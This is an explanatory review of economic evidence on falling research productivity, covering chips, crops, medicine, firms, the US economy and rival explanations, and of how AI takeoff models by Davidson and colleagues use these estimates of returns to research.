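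A lag doesn't bias the estimate of r if research effort grows at a constant rate, because effort was growing as fast twenty years ago as it is today, but it can when that rate changes. Suppose governments expanded farm research quickly until 1980 and slowly afterwards, and results take twenty years to reach the fields. Yield growth would slow after 2000, and the estimate would wrongly show falling research productivity, when the cause was the earlier slowdown in research. Research results can also depreciate as pests adapt to each new variety. Some research then only keeps yields where they are, so part of the apparent fishing out is maintenance.

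#### Farming as a whole

Yield per acre leaves out most of what farmers use. TFP for American agriculture accounts for labour, machinery and materials, and on this measure farming looks easier to improve than most single crops. The estimate of r is 0.45 with American research as the input and 0.30 with worldwide research. The right figure depends on how much American farmers gain from research done abroad. When Bloom and colleagues used GDP per person in place of the college wage, β fell to 1.5 with American research and 2.8 with worldwide research, giving an r of 0.67 and 0.36 respectively.

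The starting dates of these series may also affect their estimates of β. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* documents a surge in American farm productivity growth late in the mid-twentieth century, followed by a substantial slowdown. Industry had gone through the same pattern about twenty years earlier. The explanations the paper tests include changes in research-based knowledge over time and a wave of progress from major clusters of inventions. If the wave explanation is right, a series that starts near the wave's peak will show a steeper fall in research productivity than one that spans several waves, and its β will be too high for farming in general.

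Few people dispute the direction of the trend, but the size of β for any one crop is much less certain. A review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that other evidence broadly supports the crop results. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Clancy finds that successive technological improvements in varied fields have taken more and more research.

### Medicine

Life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States, it rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in years of life saved instead of percentages.

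For a given disease, the average gain in years of life per person is the product of three numbers: the share of all deaths that the disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in mortality from the disease. If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths, each victim loses ten years, and mortality from it falls by 5%, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05, or a tenth of a year per person.

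Research spending is hard to split by disease, so the input is the number of scientific papers about each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. A narrower version counts only papers that report clinical trials. Economists usually use papers to measure research output. Using them to measure input overstates the growth of research effort if scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work.

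Estimates of medical research productivity depend heavily on whether research is measured by papers or trials, because trials multiplied much faster. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer papers rose 3.5-fold and cancer trials 14-fold. Years of life saved per paper fell only 1.2-fold, while years saved per trial fell nearly fivefold. For breast cancer, the declines were eightfold per paper and 23-fold per trial. For heart disease, over a longer period, they were fivefold and 25-fold.

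#### Easier before harder

Cancer research productivity rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall, which these comparisons of the first year with the last don't show. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 years to less than one.

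Bloom and colleagues conclude that, at least in some areas, new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. The law of motion can't reproduce this pattern with a single value of β, because a positive β makes research productivity fall from the start. For a young field, an estimate of β may therefore depend heavily on which years the data cover.

The hump may be partly an artefact. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients who die within five years of diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis improves that figure even if the patient dies on the same day as before, because the five years start sooner. If screening spread quickly in the 1980s, cancer research would have looked unusually productive in those years and less so once screening was common. Delay could also contribute, since a treatment discovered in one decade may save most of its lives in the next.

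#### Why there is no r

Bloom and colleagues leave β blank for all the medical cases. β is the fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of a technology, and years of life saved are not a growth rate, so the value of β would depend on the units.

The estimate of r depends on how technology is measured. Suppose, as an invented example, that research on a disease grows by 4% a year. If technology is measured by life expectancy, which grows by about 0.25% a year, r is about 0.06. If it is measured by the inverse of the death rate from the disease, and that rate falls by 3% a year, r is 0.75.

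Guzey and colleagues find that even the direction of the trend depends on the scale used. They calculate that the productivity of medical research fell 1.9-fold when measured by percentage growth in life expectancy. They think it more reasonable to assume that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. If life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. They also object that Bloom and colleagues chose a linear scale for medicine because life expectancy had historically risen in a straight line, a choice that nearly guarantees that measured productivity falls whenever research grows. This objection is fair against the claim about ideas, but not against the narrower claim about exponential growth.

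#### New drugs

Drug approvals are simpler to count. The output is the number of new molecular entities (drugs that are not versions of existing ones) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. The input is research spending by members of the US drug industry's trade association. By 2007, approvals per unit of research effort were one-eleventh of their 1970 level.

In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this decline Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline is steeper by this measure than per researcher, because skilled workers' pay has risen faster than prices.

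Research productivity more than doubled between 2007 and 2015, which reduced the fall since 1970 from 11-fold to about fivefold, even though research effort had risen 15-fold by then. Bloom and colleagues put the average decline over the whole period at 3.5% a year, a figure that describes neither the long fall nor the recovery. Counting approvals also gives every drug the same weight, whether it is a cure or a modest addition to a crowded market. Only two or three of the new drugs in a typical year become commercial successes. One could calculate an r by treating the number of drugs ever approved as the measure of technology, but the tenth cholesterol drug would then add as much as the first.

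### Firms

Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges, to check whether their case studies of chips, crops and diseases were typical. They measured input as each firm's own research spending, and output as the growth of its sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade.

Economists use sales to measure ideas because a firm with a better product or process expands. In standard models, workers move between firms until they earn the same everywhere, which also evens out sales per worker. A firm's technical lead then shows up in its size rather than in its sales per worker. Market value is also useful because share prices respond quickly to news of patents.

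Bloom and colleagues started with 15,128 firms that reported some research after 1980 and kept only those that met three conditions:

- The firm had at least three yearly growth figures in a decade.
- Its average growth in that decade was positive, since shrinking can hardly be the result of innovation.
- It appeared in at least two consecutive decades. The years 2008 and 2009 were left out because of the financial crisis.

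The sales samples cover 1,712 firms over two decades, 469 over three and 149 over four. In the three-decade sample, research effort per firm rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose in only about 12% of firms and was roughly constant in about 4%.

An r near 1 makes firms look far easier to improve than farms or the economy, but several features of the data raise the estimate. The β of 1.1 for sales implies that these firms' sales grew by about 10% a year after inflation. Such fast growth is not surprising, because the sample excludes the decades in which firms shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included the weaker performers and set every growth rate below 1% to 1%, the sample doubled to 986 firms. Research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year, but average growth must have been lower, which means a higher β and a lower r.

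A firm's sales can also rise without any improvement in technology, for example when it takes customers from a rival, merges with another company or runs an advertising campaign. The firm estimates are therefore better evidence that the decline is widespread than of how quickly research improves a technology.

The slowdown problem is worst for firms. Their sales growth fell by more than half over the three decades, and the fall in research productivity includes that slowdown. Dividing average sales growth by the growth of research effort gives a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 0.9 for 1/β. So whether the typical firm is above or below the threshold of 1 depends on why its growth slowed. Companies often go public while they are young and growing fast, then slow down as they mature. If that explains the slowdown, it has little to do with ideas running out, and 1.5 is the better guide.

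In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the firm-level analysis for Germany and China and found research productivity falling in both countries. The decline is therefore probably not peculiar to American companies or accounting. But because they followed the same approach, their results can't show how much of the decline comes from firms growing older.

### The whole economy

Research productivity could fall for every existing product without falling for the economy as a whole, as long as people kept inventing new kinds of product, as they did with steam, electricity and semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues test this with data for the entire American economy. They measure output as TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s, and input as national investment in "intellectual property products" divided by the wage of skilled workers. Most of that investment is research and development,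 but it also includes software, books, music and films.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but it recovered slightly in the 1990s, when growth picked up by more than research effort did.

The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in this decline. The rest, a factor of 1.8, comes from slower TFP growth. This makes a visible difference to β:

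- Counting only the rise in effort, β is 4.3% divided by TFP growth of about 1.6%, or 2.6, and r is 0.38.
- Counting the slowdown as well, β is 5.1% divided by 1.6%, or 3.1, and r is 0.32.

The working paper gave a slightly faster decline, 5.3% a year, and a β of 3.4. With the two alternative wage series in the appendix, β is 2.5 or 2.6, so r is about 0.4. The value of λ also matters a little here, because growth was not steady. Setting λ to 0.75 lowers β to about 2.5 and leaves r at 0.31.

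The cause of the slowdown determines how much of it belongs in the calculation. *Pro productivity policies in the US* (2025) attributes the slow growth of American labour productivity since 1970 largely to TFP, and cites evidence that both innovation and business dynamism have declined. Business dynamism is the movement of workers and capital to the firms that use them best. When it weakens, TFP growth slows even if research works as well as ever, and the higher r is then more accurate. But if reallocation supplied part of TFP growth in earlier decades, when dynamism was strong, then research contributed less of that growth, and r is lower than either figure.

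American research also accounts for only part of the progress in American technology. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold in the three and a half decades after 1981. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity would fall about as much with such wider counts as with American ones, or more.

The value of r again depends on the scale used to measure technology. Growth models often use a measure that multiplies the effectiveness of labour alone instead of TFP, as Bloom and colleagues do in one part of their paper. If capital receives a third of income, this measure grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, and r rises from 0.32 to 0.48.

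### Does TFP measure ideas?

Guzey and colleagues argue that no one should use TFP to measure innovation. TFP is a residual, the part of growth that measured labour and capital don't explain, so it reflects recessions, regulation, management and data errors as well as technology.

Their best example is the period from 1973 to 1982, when American TFP fell by about 2%. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Other rich countries have had much longer declines. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Britain's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2003.

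The method used for the United States gives a nonsensical result when applied to Italy. If research effort grew while TFP fell, r would be negative, implying that Italian research made technology worse. Italy presumably adopted much the same technology as its neighbours while other parts of its economy performed badly. This problem affects American data less if American firms are mostly at the technological frontier, but it still appears in the years after 1973.

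Guzey and colleagues also argue that TFP increasingly misses innovation because so much of it is free. Wikipedia replaced paid encyclopedias, so measured output fell even though readers got more. Many of the most talented graduates now work at companies such as Google, whose main product is free to its users. The time people spend on free entertainment may even draw research away from the industries TFP covers.

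Bloom and colleagues anticipated some of this. They concede in their paper that reallocation affects TFP, but argue that reasonable corrections would not change the basic result. In their 2018 presentation they listed mismeasured growth among the ways they could be wrong, and added that the error would have to be substantial. The reply that Guzey and colleagues printed relies on the argument that linear growth would only strengthen the case, and does not defend TFP as a measure. That argument has force for the United States, where Guzey and colleagues find that TFP has grown linearly since 1950. As with corn, linear growth with a growing research workforce means that r is below 1, provided growth is measured correctly.

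For r to reach 1 on the ratio of growth rates, technology would have to have grown as fast as research effort, by 4.3% a year instead of the 1.6% measured by TFP. Over the seven decades in the data, it would have improved 23-fold, compared with a little more than threefold in the official figures, so those figures would have to understate the improvement by a factor of seven.

Guzey and colleagues offer a thought experiment that helps judge whether this is plausible. They ask readers who earn $200,000 whether they would rather lose the internet or half their salary. Suppose everyone would give up half their income to keep the internet, which would mean it has doubled real incomes, and suppose official statistics recorded none of that gain. Spread over the whole period, the missing doubling would add just under 1 percentage point a year to growth and raise the ratio from 0.38 to about 0.6.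 The true r would be somewhat higher, since growth would then have been speeding up in recent decades, but on the ratio alone the American economy would need almost two more such doublings to reach the threshold.

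## Does falling research productivity mean that ideas are harder to find?

The estimates of r so far attribute the whole fall in research productivity to technologies becoming harder to improve. Some economists attribute part of it to less able researchers, a growing body of knowledge to learn, ideas that no longer raise output, or rivalry between firms. Others argue that growth was never exponential.

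For someone modeling AI, it matters how much of the fall each cause explains and whether AI systems doing research would face the same problem. Suppose that a cause lowers research productivity by x% a year, and that AI systems would escape it. With λ = 1, the r that applies to them is then

r = growth rate of the technology / (yearly fall in research productivity − x)

An x of 1 raises r from 0.32 to 0.40 for the American economy and from 5.2 to 6.0 for chips. If the problem would affect AI systems as much as it affects people, the uncorrected r is the better guide.

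### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that as the research profession grew, it had to recruit people it would once have turned away. The share of American workers doing research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the newcomers were less able than existing researchers, output per researcher fell even if ideas were no harder to find.

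Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their pay. In their model, people differ in a general ability that pays off in any graduate job, and in separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. Each person decides whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Two facts about pay indicate how much weaker the newcomers were:

- Pay became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates between 1960 and 2017, as it would if both groups were taking in weaker people.
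- Researchers who left for other work between 2010 and 2015 had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. The people closest to the edge of the profession therefore seem less able than its average member.

The model implies that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all of the decline comes from more people going to college, as graduates rose from 10% to 37% of the workforce. In a 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu extend the period to 2021 and find a fall of 53%, the same yearly rate.

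Dividing research spending by wages doesn't remove this effect, because lower average ability also lowers the average wage. Ekerdt and Wu show that the calculation gives the number of people without adjusting for their quality. Their estimate suggests that the extra percentage point of yearly wage growth that Bloom and colleagues tried in their appendix was about the right size.

The correction raises r substantially. If TFP grows at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers at 2.6%, the correction lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. That is just above the threshold at which a feedback loop accelerates, but the growth rate of 2.6% looks low. Ekerdt and Wu also report that the number of researchers rose about sixfold over the period, which is 3.1% a year. At that rate, the correction raises r from 0.48 to 0.76. In Bloom and colleagues' longer series for the American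 economy, subtracting 1.2 points a year raises r from 0.32 to 0.42, assuming that ability fell as fast before 1960 as it did after.

Evidence that doesn't depend on pay also points to falling ability. Ekerdt and Wu compare two American surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change. In patent records, inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for patent year.

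The size of the fall in ability is less certain than its direction, because the model attributes all of the growing inequality in graduates' pay to ability. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, so part of the rise may have had a more general cause, though Ekerdt and Wu doubt that this part was large. Their sensitivity figures imply that if a tenth of the rise in inequality had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% too large. But the model's result for college graduates is close to that of Carneiro and Lee, who had earlier calculated that graduates' pay advantage would have been around 30% higher if graduates' average ability had not declined since 1960. The model's figure is 32%.

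Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability in this way, because every copy is equally able. An r estimated from a human workforce of declining average ability is therefore too low for automated research. Identical copies may be more likely than people to pursue the same ideas, but that duplication should be counted in λ.

### More to learn

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that as knowledge grows, researchers are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams. Jones used a model to connect these trends to economic growth, but did not test the connection with data on output.

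Longer training probably explains less of the measured decline than one might expect. Research budgets mostly exclude people's years as students, so those years don't count as research effort. Having more to learn would lower measured productivity mainly if researchers lose their most inventive years to study, or if larger teams of narrower specialists spend more time coordinating.

The effect of having more to learn is also hard to separate from falling ability. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that if inventors now gain less from experience because there is more to know, later inventors will look less productive even if they are just as talented. Team size doesn't seem to explain the gap in citations. After adjusting for technical field and number of co-authors, inventors who started in the 2010s still have 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s.

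In the law of motion, the burden of knowledge is part of β, because it grows as the technology improves. It does make progress harder for people, but AI systems would bear less of it. Each human researcher starts from nothing, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy has the same knowledge. A single system can also cover many fields, which reduces the need for teams of specialists. AI systems would still have to absorb each new finding, through retraining or by reading as they work, and large groups of them would still have to coordinate. An r based on human research is therefore probably too low for AI systems, but the evidence on ages and team sizes doesn't show by how much.

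### More patents, slower growth

Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth, without counting ideas directly. Fort and colleagues object that this assumes ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. They also point out that the law of motion can fit any history of research and growth if β can differ for each sector and period. β may then reflect regulation or changes in competition.

To find out where the decline occurs, Fort and colleagues study two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They use confidential Census Bureau records from 1977 to 2021 on private American firms with employees, matched to the firms' patents.

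There is little sign that research has become less effective at producing patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more by 2016. Fort and colleagues also tested for a general decline in patenting that changes in research did not explain, and found a statistically significant one in only two of 18 specifications.

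Measured research productivity depends on which firms are studied. Among companies listed on American stock exchanges, patents per dollar of research fell, but citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Bloom and colleagues used listed companies for their firm estimates. The share of American patents that Fort and colleagues could match to listed companies fell from 63% to 55% over the period.

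The relationship between patents and growth also did not weaken. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. Growth nevertheless slowed after 2002 for reasons that affected all firms, regardless of how much they patented. Fort and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that firms now gain less from one another's ideas.

#### Can both sides be right?

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they count ideas differently. As with transistors, research productivity can rise if each idea counts as a fixed addition, as in a patent count, and fall if each idea counts as a percentage improvement.

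Under steady growth, patents per unit of research rise only if the stock of ideas grows faster than research effort, that is, if r is above 1. So the patent data, taken at face value, imply an r above 1 when ideas are measured by patents. The sector estimates measure ideas by productivity instead, and a 1% larger stock of patents may raise productivity by much less than 1%. To use invented numbers, if r is 1.2 for patents and a 1% larger stock of patents raises productivity by 0.3%, then r for productivity is 0.36, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure for the American economy.

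Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas firms don't patent may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. Their estimates are not causal either, although they compare each firm with itself over time, so lasting differences between firms in research and patenting don't bias them.

Some evidence from science suggests that discovery itself has become harder. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, reports that by a measure based on Nobel prizes, work done in the 1980s doesn't especially stand out from work done in the 1940s to the 1970s, even though scientists published many more papers in the 1980s. Scientists don't have to sell their discoveries, so weak competition between firms can't explain this. But Clancy acknowledges that prizes are an idiosyncratic measure.

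#### From a better algorithm to a better AI system

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization where Goldschlag works, discusses what this dispute means for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, enough AI researchers could bring back rapid productivity growth, but adding researchers may do much less for the economy if the obstacle is turning ideas into output.

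The software feedback loop depends less on that second step. A developer that finds a better training method can use it in its next model without waiting for customers or regulators. So if ideas have stopped turning into growth, estimates of r based on TFP or sales are too low for software. This applies much less to the estimates for chips and crops, where economists measured transistor density and yield per acre directly.

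### Rivalry and defensive research

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also conclude that research has not become less effective. Using Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they find that an extra dollar of research raises a firm's output by much more than it used to. They think growth has stagnated anyway because rivals' research has become more effective too, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner.

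Faster obsolescence can lower measured research productivity even when researchers are as productive as before. Suppose a firm's researchers add 20% a year to its stock of useful knowledge and 10% becomes obsolete, so the stock grows by 10%. If obsolescence rises to 15% and the researchers still add 20%, the stock grows by only 5%. An economist who divided the firm's growth by its research effort would find that research productivity had halved.

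Faster obsolescence explains falling research productivity better for single firms than for the whole economy. When a firm loses customers because a rival has a better product, its sales fall, but the customers gain. Faster obsolescence would then lower research productivity as measured from firm data, but not as measured from TFP. To explain slow TFP growth as well, much of what firms gain from research would have to be other firms' losses. Ando and colleagues find, however, that faster obsolescence slows the accumulation of research capital, which reduces its contribution to productivity growth.

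Bloom and colleagues raise a related possibility, that firms now do more defensive research, which protects their market position instead of improving a technology. If the defensive share has risen, research aimed at improvement has grown more slowly than total spending, and the sector estimates of r are too low.

Only an extreme shift toward defensive research would bring the American economy to the threshold. If no research was defensive in the 1930s and half was by the 2000s, useful research rose 11.5-fold instead of 23-fold, and the ratio of growth rates rises from 0.38 to 0.49. For the ratio to reach the threshold of 1, about 86% of research would have to have been defensive by the 2000s.

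Rivalry may distort the result for AI, depending on whether the model describes one company's research or the whole industry's. In a single company's feedback loop, software that a competitor has overtaken loses market value but can still do research, so estimates from firms' sales are too low. A model of the whole industry should allow for some of the same waste from rivalry, since competing developers may keep their methods secret and repeat one another's work. For such a model, the uncorrected figures may be about right.

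### Growth by addition

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether there is a slowdown to explain. He finds that in many countries and periods, total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. When TFP rises this way, its percentage growth rate falls even if nothing has gone wrong. American TFP has followed this pattern for about 90 years, according to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where Philippon works.

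Over longer periods, the line has become steeper on rare occasions. The 2023 version of the paper dates these changes to around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

A comment in an online discussion of Philippon's paper cites a reanalysis that found that exponential growth fits the long-run data better. According to the comment, straight-line (additive) growth fits recent data better mainly because of how the models treat random errors. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since repeated the comparison for the United States and again favoured additive growth. They also report that professional forecasts fit the additive model and not the exponential one. Forecasts avoid some of the difficulty with errors, but forecasters may only be extending the recent trend.

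People sometimes take additive growth to mean that ideas are not getting harder to find, but it makes the estimate of r lower. As with corn, constant yearly gains from a growing research workforce imply an r below 1. The yearly gain, θ · A^(1−β) · S^λ, stays constant only if the fall in A^(1−β) exactly offsets the rise in S^λ:

(β − 1) · g_A = λ · g_S, and therefore β = 1 + λ · g_S / g_A

If λ is 1, research effort grows at 4.3% a year and TFP grows at 1.6%, then β is 3.7 and r is 0.27. This r is lower than the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data because a straight line implies a larger slowdown than they measured.

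The formula also implies that β can't stay constant, because TFP's growth rate g_A falls as TFP rises linearly. If research effort keeps growing at 4.3%, β will be 5.3 and r will be 0.19 when TFP growth reaches 1%. A takeoff model that holds β at its historical average would then overestimate progress in the later stages of the feedback loop.

None of this shows how yearly gains would respond to far more research. A constant gain could mean that the technology was getting harder to improve just fast enough to cancel the growth in research. It could also mean that research had little effect on TFP, in which case λ and r would both be close to zero. And a model with rare upward steps is consistent with automated research causing another one. Additive growth therefore lowers the estimate for the whole economy, but it is little evidence about whether AI systems would do better or worse than people.

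### Researchers and their equipment

Research also needs laboratories, instruments and computers. Fort and colleagues mention recent work in which researchers and equipment are complements, so adding one without the other brings diminishing gains. In that work, a shortage of equipment helps explain why ideas seem harder to find.

The sectors with human researchers could buy more equipment as they hired more people. In the software feedback loop, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, so each researcher has less computing power for experiments. If experiments are essential, the estimates from those sectors are too high for automated research.

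### How each explanation changes the estimate for AI

| Explanation | A sector's r, used for automated research, is |
|---|---|
| Less able researchers | Too low |
| Burden of knowledge | Probably too low |
| Ideas no longer turn into growth | Too low if based on TFP or sales; about right for chips and crops |
| Rivalry and defensive research | Too low for one company's software; about right for an industry of competing developers |
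| Additive growth | Too high for the whole economy; neutral on whether AI would differ from people |
| Shortage of research equipment | Too high |

More of these explanations raise r than lower it, but their effects can't simply be added together. For example, falling ability and the burden of knowledge both explain the lower productivity of recent inventors, so a modeler who corrected fully for each would count the same decline twice.

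The American economy's r would reach 1 only if causes that wouldn't affect AI systems accounted for about 3.5 of the 5.1 percentage points by which research productivity fell each year. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, falling ability among researchers accounts for about 1.2 points. The other 2.3 points would have to come from causes whose size is much less certain.

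## How have forecasters of AI takeoff used these estimates?

Takeoff modelers mostly estimate r for AI software from data on algorithms. They use economists' estimates for other sectors to justify the law of motion, to judge whether a high r for software is plausible, and to guess how r will change as software improves. For chips and the economy as a whole, they use economists' estimates directly, because both are part of what they forecast.

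### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Bloom and colleagues' results come up there as an objection, since research that keeps getting harder seems to rule out such growth. Davidson writes φ for 1 − β and uses these values (the last two columns convert them, with λ set to 1):

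| | φ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, from Bloom and colleagues | −2.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer hardware, from Bloom and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Machine-learning software, from Besiroglu (2020) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.7 |

Davidson accepts the economy's steep returns and argues that growth could still explode, because an economy with advanced AI could build its own workers. Suppose machines, including AI systems, do all production and all research. Let K be the stock of machines and s the share of output that goes into building more of them. In simplified form,

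growth rate of K = s · A

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · K

Any improvement in technology makes the stock of machines, K, grow faster. A high β slows the improvement but can't stop it, because K keeps rising. Growth therefore accelerates whatever the value of β. With an r of 0.32, the software feedback loop would fizzle out, but growth could still accelerate in an economy that can build more machines.

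The value of β still determines how long the acceleration takes. On the path that these two equations approach, the time needed for the machine stock's growth rate to rise from one level to another is

(1 + β) × (1/starting rate − 1/final rate)

Growth takes about 120 years to rise from 3% to 30% a year with the economy's β, and 36 years with the β for chips. If automation itself lifted growth to 10% at the start, the remaining rise would take about 27 years with the first β and 8 years with the second. So the sector estimates greatly affect timing, even where they don't determine whether growth accelerates.

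Davidson also discusses a harder case, from a 2017 model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Machines do all the research, but making goods still requires people, whose number is fixed. Output and the number of machines the economy can afford then rise only as technology improves. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(1−β), which rises only if β is below 1. With λ = 1, this is the same threshold as in the software loop, and the estimate of β for the American economy is well above it.

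Davidson concedes that this could happen but gives three reasons to expect explosive growth anyway. First, growth would speed up temporarily while machines took over research. Second, automated researchers might then find ways to automate production too, which Davidson considers the most convincing reason. Third, the sectors that matter most for making more AI, hardware and software, seem to have far better returns than average. Davidson sketches a toy model in which these sectors drive growth in the rest of the economy, an idea that the 2026 model of linked research sectors develops much further.

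Davidson also uses this record to interpret economic history. World growth accelerated over thousands of years, but in the richest countries it stopped accelerating around 1900. Davidson thinks the main cause was that families stopped having more children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Another possible explanation is that research became much harder in the twentieth century. In several growth models, however, the change in family size ends the acceleration even if research stays fairly easy. If population had kept responding to income, growth in these models would have kept accelerating, even with returns diminishing as steeply as Bloom and colleagues measured.

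Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, but also regarded stagnation as highly plausible. Without advanced AI, the same data suggest that economic growth should slow if ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers grows more slowly.

### Chips as part of the forecast

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* moved from the economy to AI development. It credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of its core ideas. Open Philanthropy's summary defines the report's central quantity, effective compute, as physical computing power multiplied by the quality of software. If software becomes ten times as efficient, one unit of computation does the work that previously took ten. Davidson simulated research on software, research on hardware and growing spending on AI training, all of which raise effective compute.

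Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending, so their continuously compounded growth rates add up. If software improves by 50% a year, computing power per dollar by 30% and spending by 40%, effective compute grows by 120%. Hardware returns therefore enter the calculation directly. A modeler who uses the historical r for chips to forecast chips has to assume that the trend will continue, but not that two different technologies behave alike. The *GATE* model uses Davidson's hardware value in the same way.

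The best-known result is that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the report. In this model, the wider economy responds less easily than AI capabilities do. If AI could do unlimited thinking while physical capital and technology stayed the same, GDP would rise only about fourfold. Davidson therefore measured the takeoff mainly by what AI can do and reported economic growth as well.

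Research on better chips can accelerate AI progress, but only after firms build factories and manufacture the chips. In later work with Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden, Davidson looks at what could happen before then, holding the stock of chips fixed. Hardware returns don't directly enter such a forecast and can serve only as a comparison.

### Support for the equation

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson cite the economic record as evidence that each doubling of cumulative research gives a fixed number of doublings in technology. Besides experience curves, they cite economy-wide trends. Research spending, the number of scientists and engineers, and the number of scientific papers have all grown exponentially for decades, while income per person has grown exponentially but more slowly. The law of motion can explain this pattern, and Eth and Davidson note that many rival growth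 models can't easily explain it. They add that Bloom and colleagues applied the same equation to many separate technologies, and that AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both risen roughly exponentially.

This evidence supports the form of the equation only weakly, and it doesn't favour any particular r. When any two quantities grow at steady rates, the ratio of their doubling times is constant, whether or not one causes the other. For example, the price of a university education and the number of transistors on a chip would pass the same test over a period when both grew steadily. A stronger test would examine a field in which research effort sped up or slowed down sharply, and check whether the technology responded as the equation predicts.

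Computing power for AI grew along with the number of researchers and let them run more and larger experiments. If these experiments drove much of the software progress, the ratio of software growth to researcher growth overstates what researchers alone achieved. Eth and Davidson discuss this problem at length.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also use the equation to estimate how much progress would speed up at the moment when AI takes over all AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their version of the law of motion, research has two inputs, labour and computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5. The stepping-on-toes parameter λ is 0.6, and they apply it only to the number of researchers working side by side:

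- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8.
- Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't get in anyone's way.

Together, these changes make software progress about 15 times as fast. AI researchers gave comparable estimates in surveys, from about 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easier improvements by then.

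### Software beside hardware

Eth and Davidson take their values of r for software from several kinds of algorithm:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of experience needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a common type of optimization | 1.1 |
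| Median family of algorithms, on large problems | about 4 |

Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates. Eth and Davidson calculate the last by dividing a 28% yearly improvement in the median family of algorithms by roughly 7% yearly growth in research effort. They infer the 7% from American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and warn readers to treat the result with particular caution.

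Eth and Davidson then allow for improvements that these measurements miss. Methods applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning or giving the model tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Gains in what AI can do, rather than how efficiently it does it, might raise r by up to the same factor. With these adjustments, their best guess for r becomes about 1 to 4. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of hardware is fixed, because researchers would then not have growing computing power for experiments.

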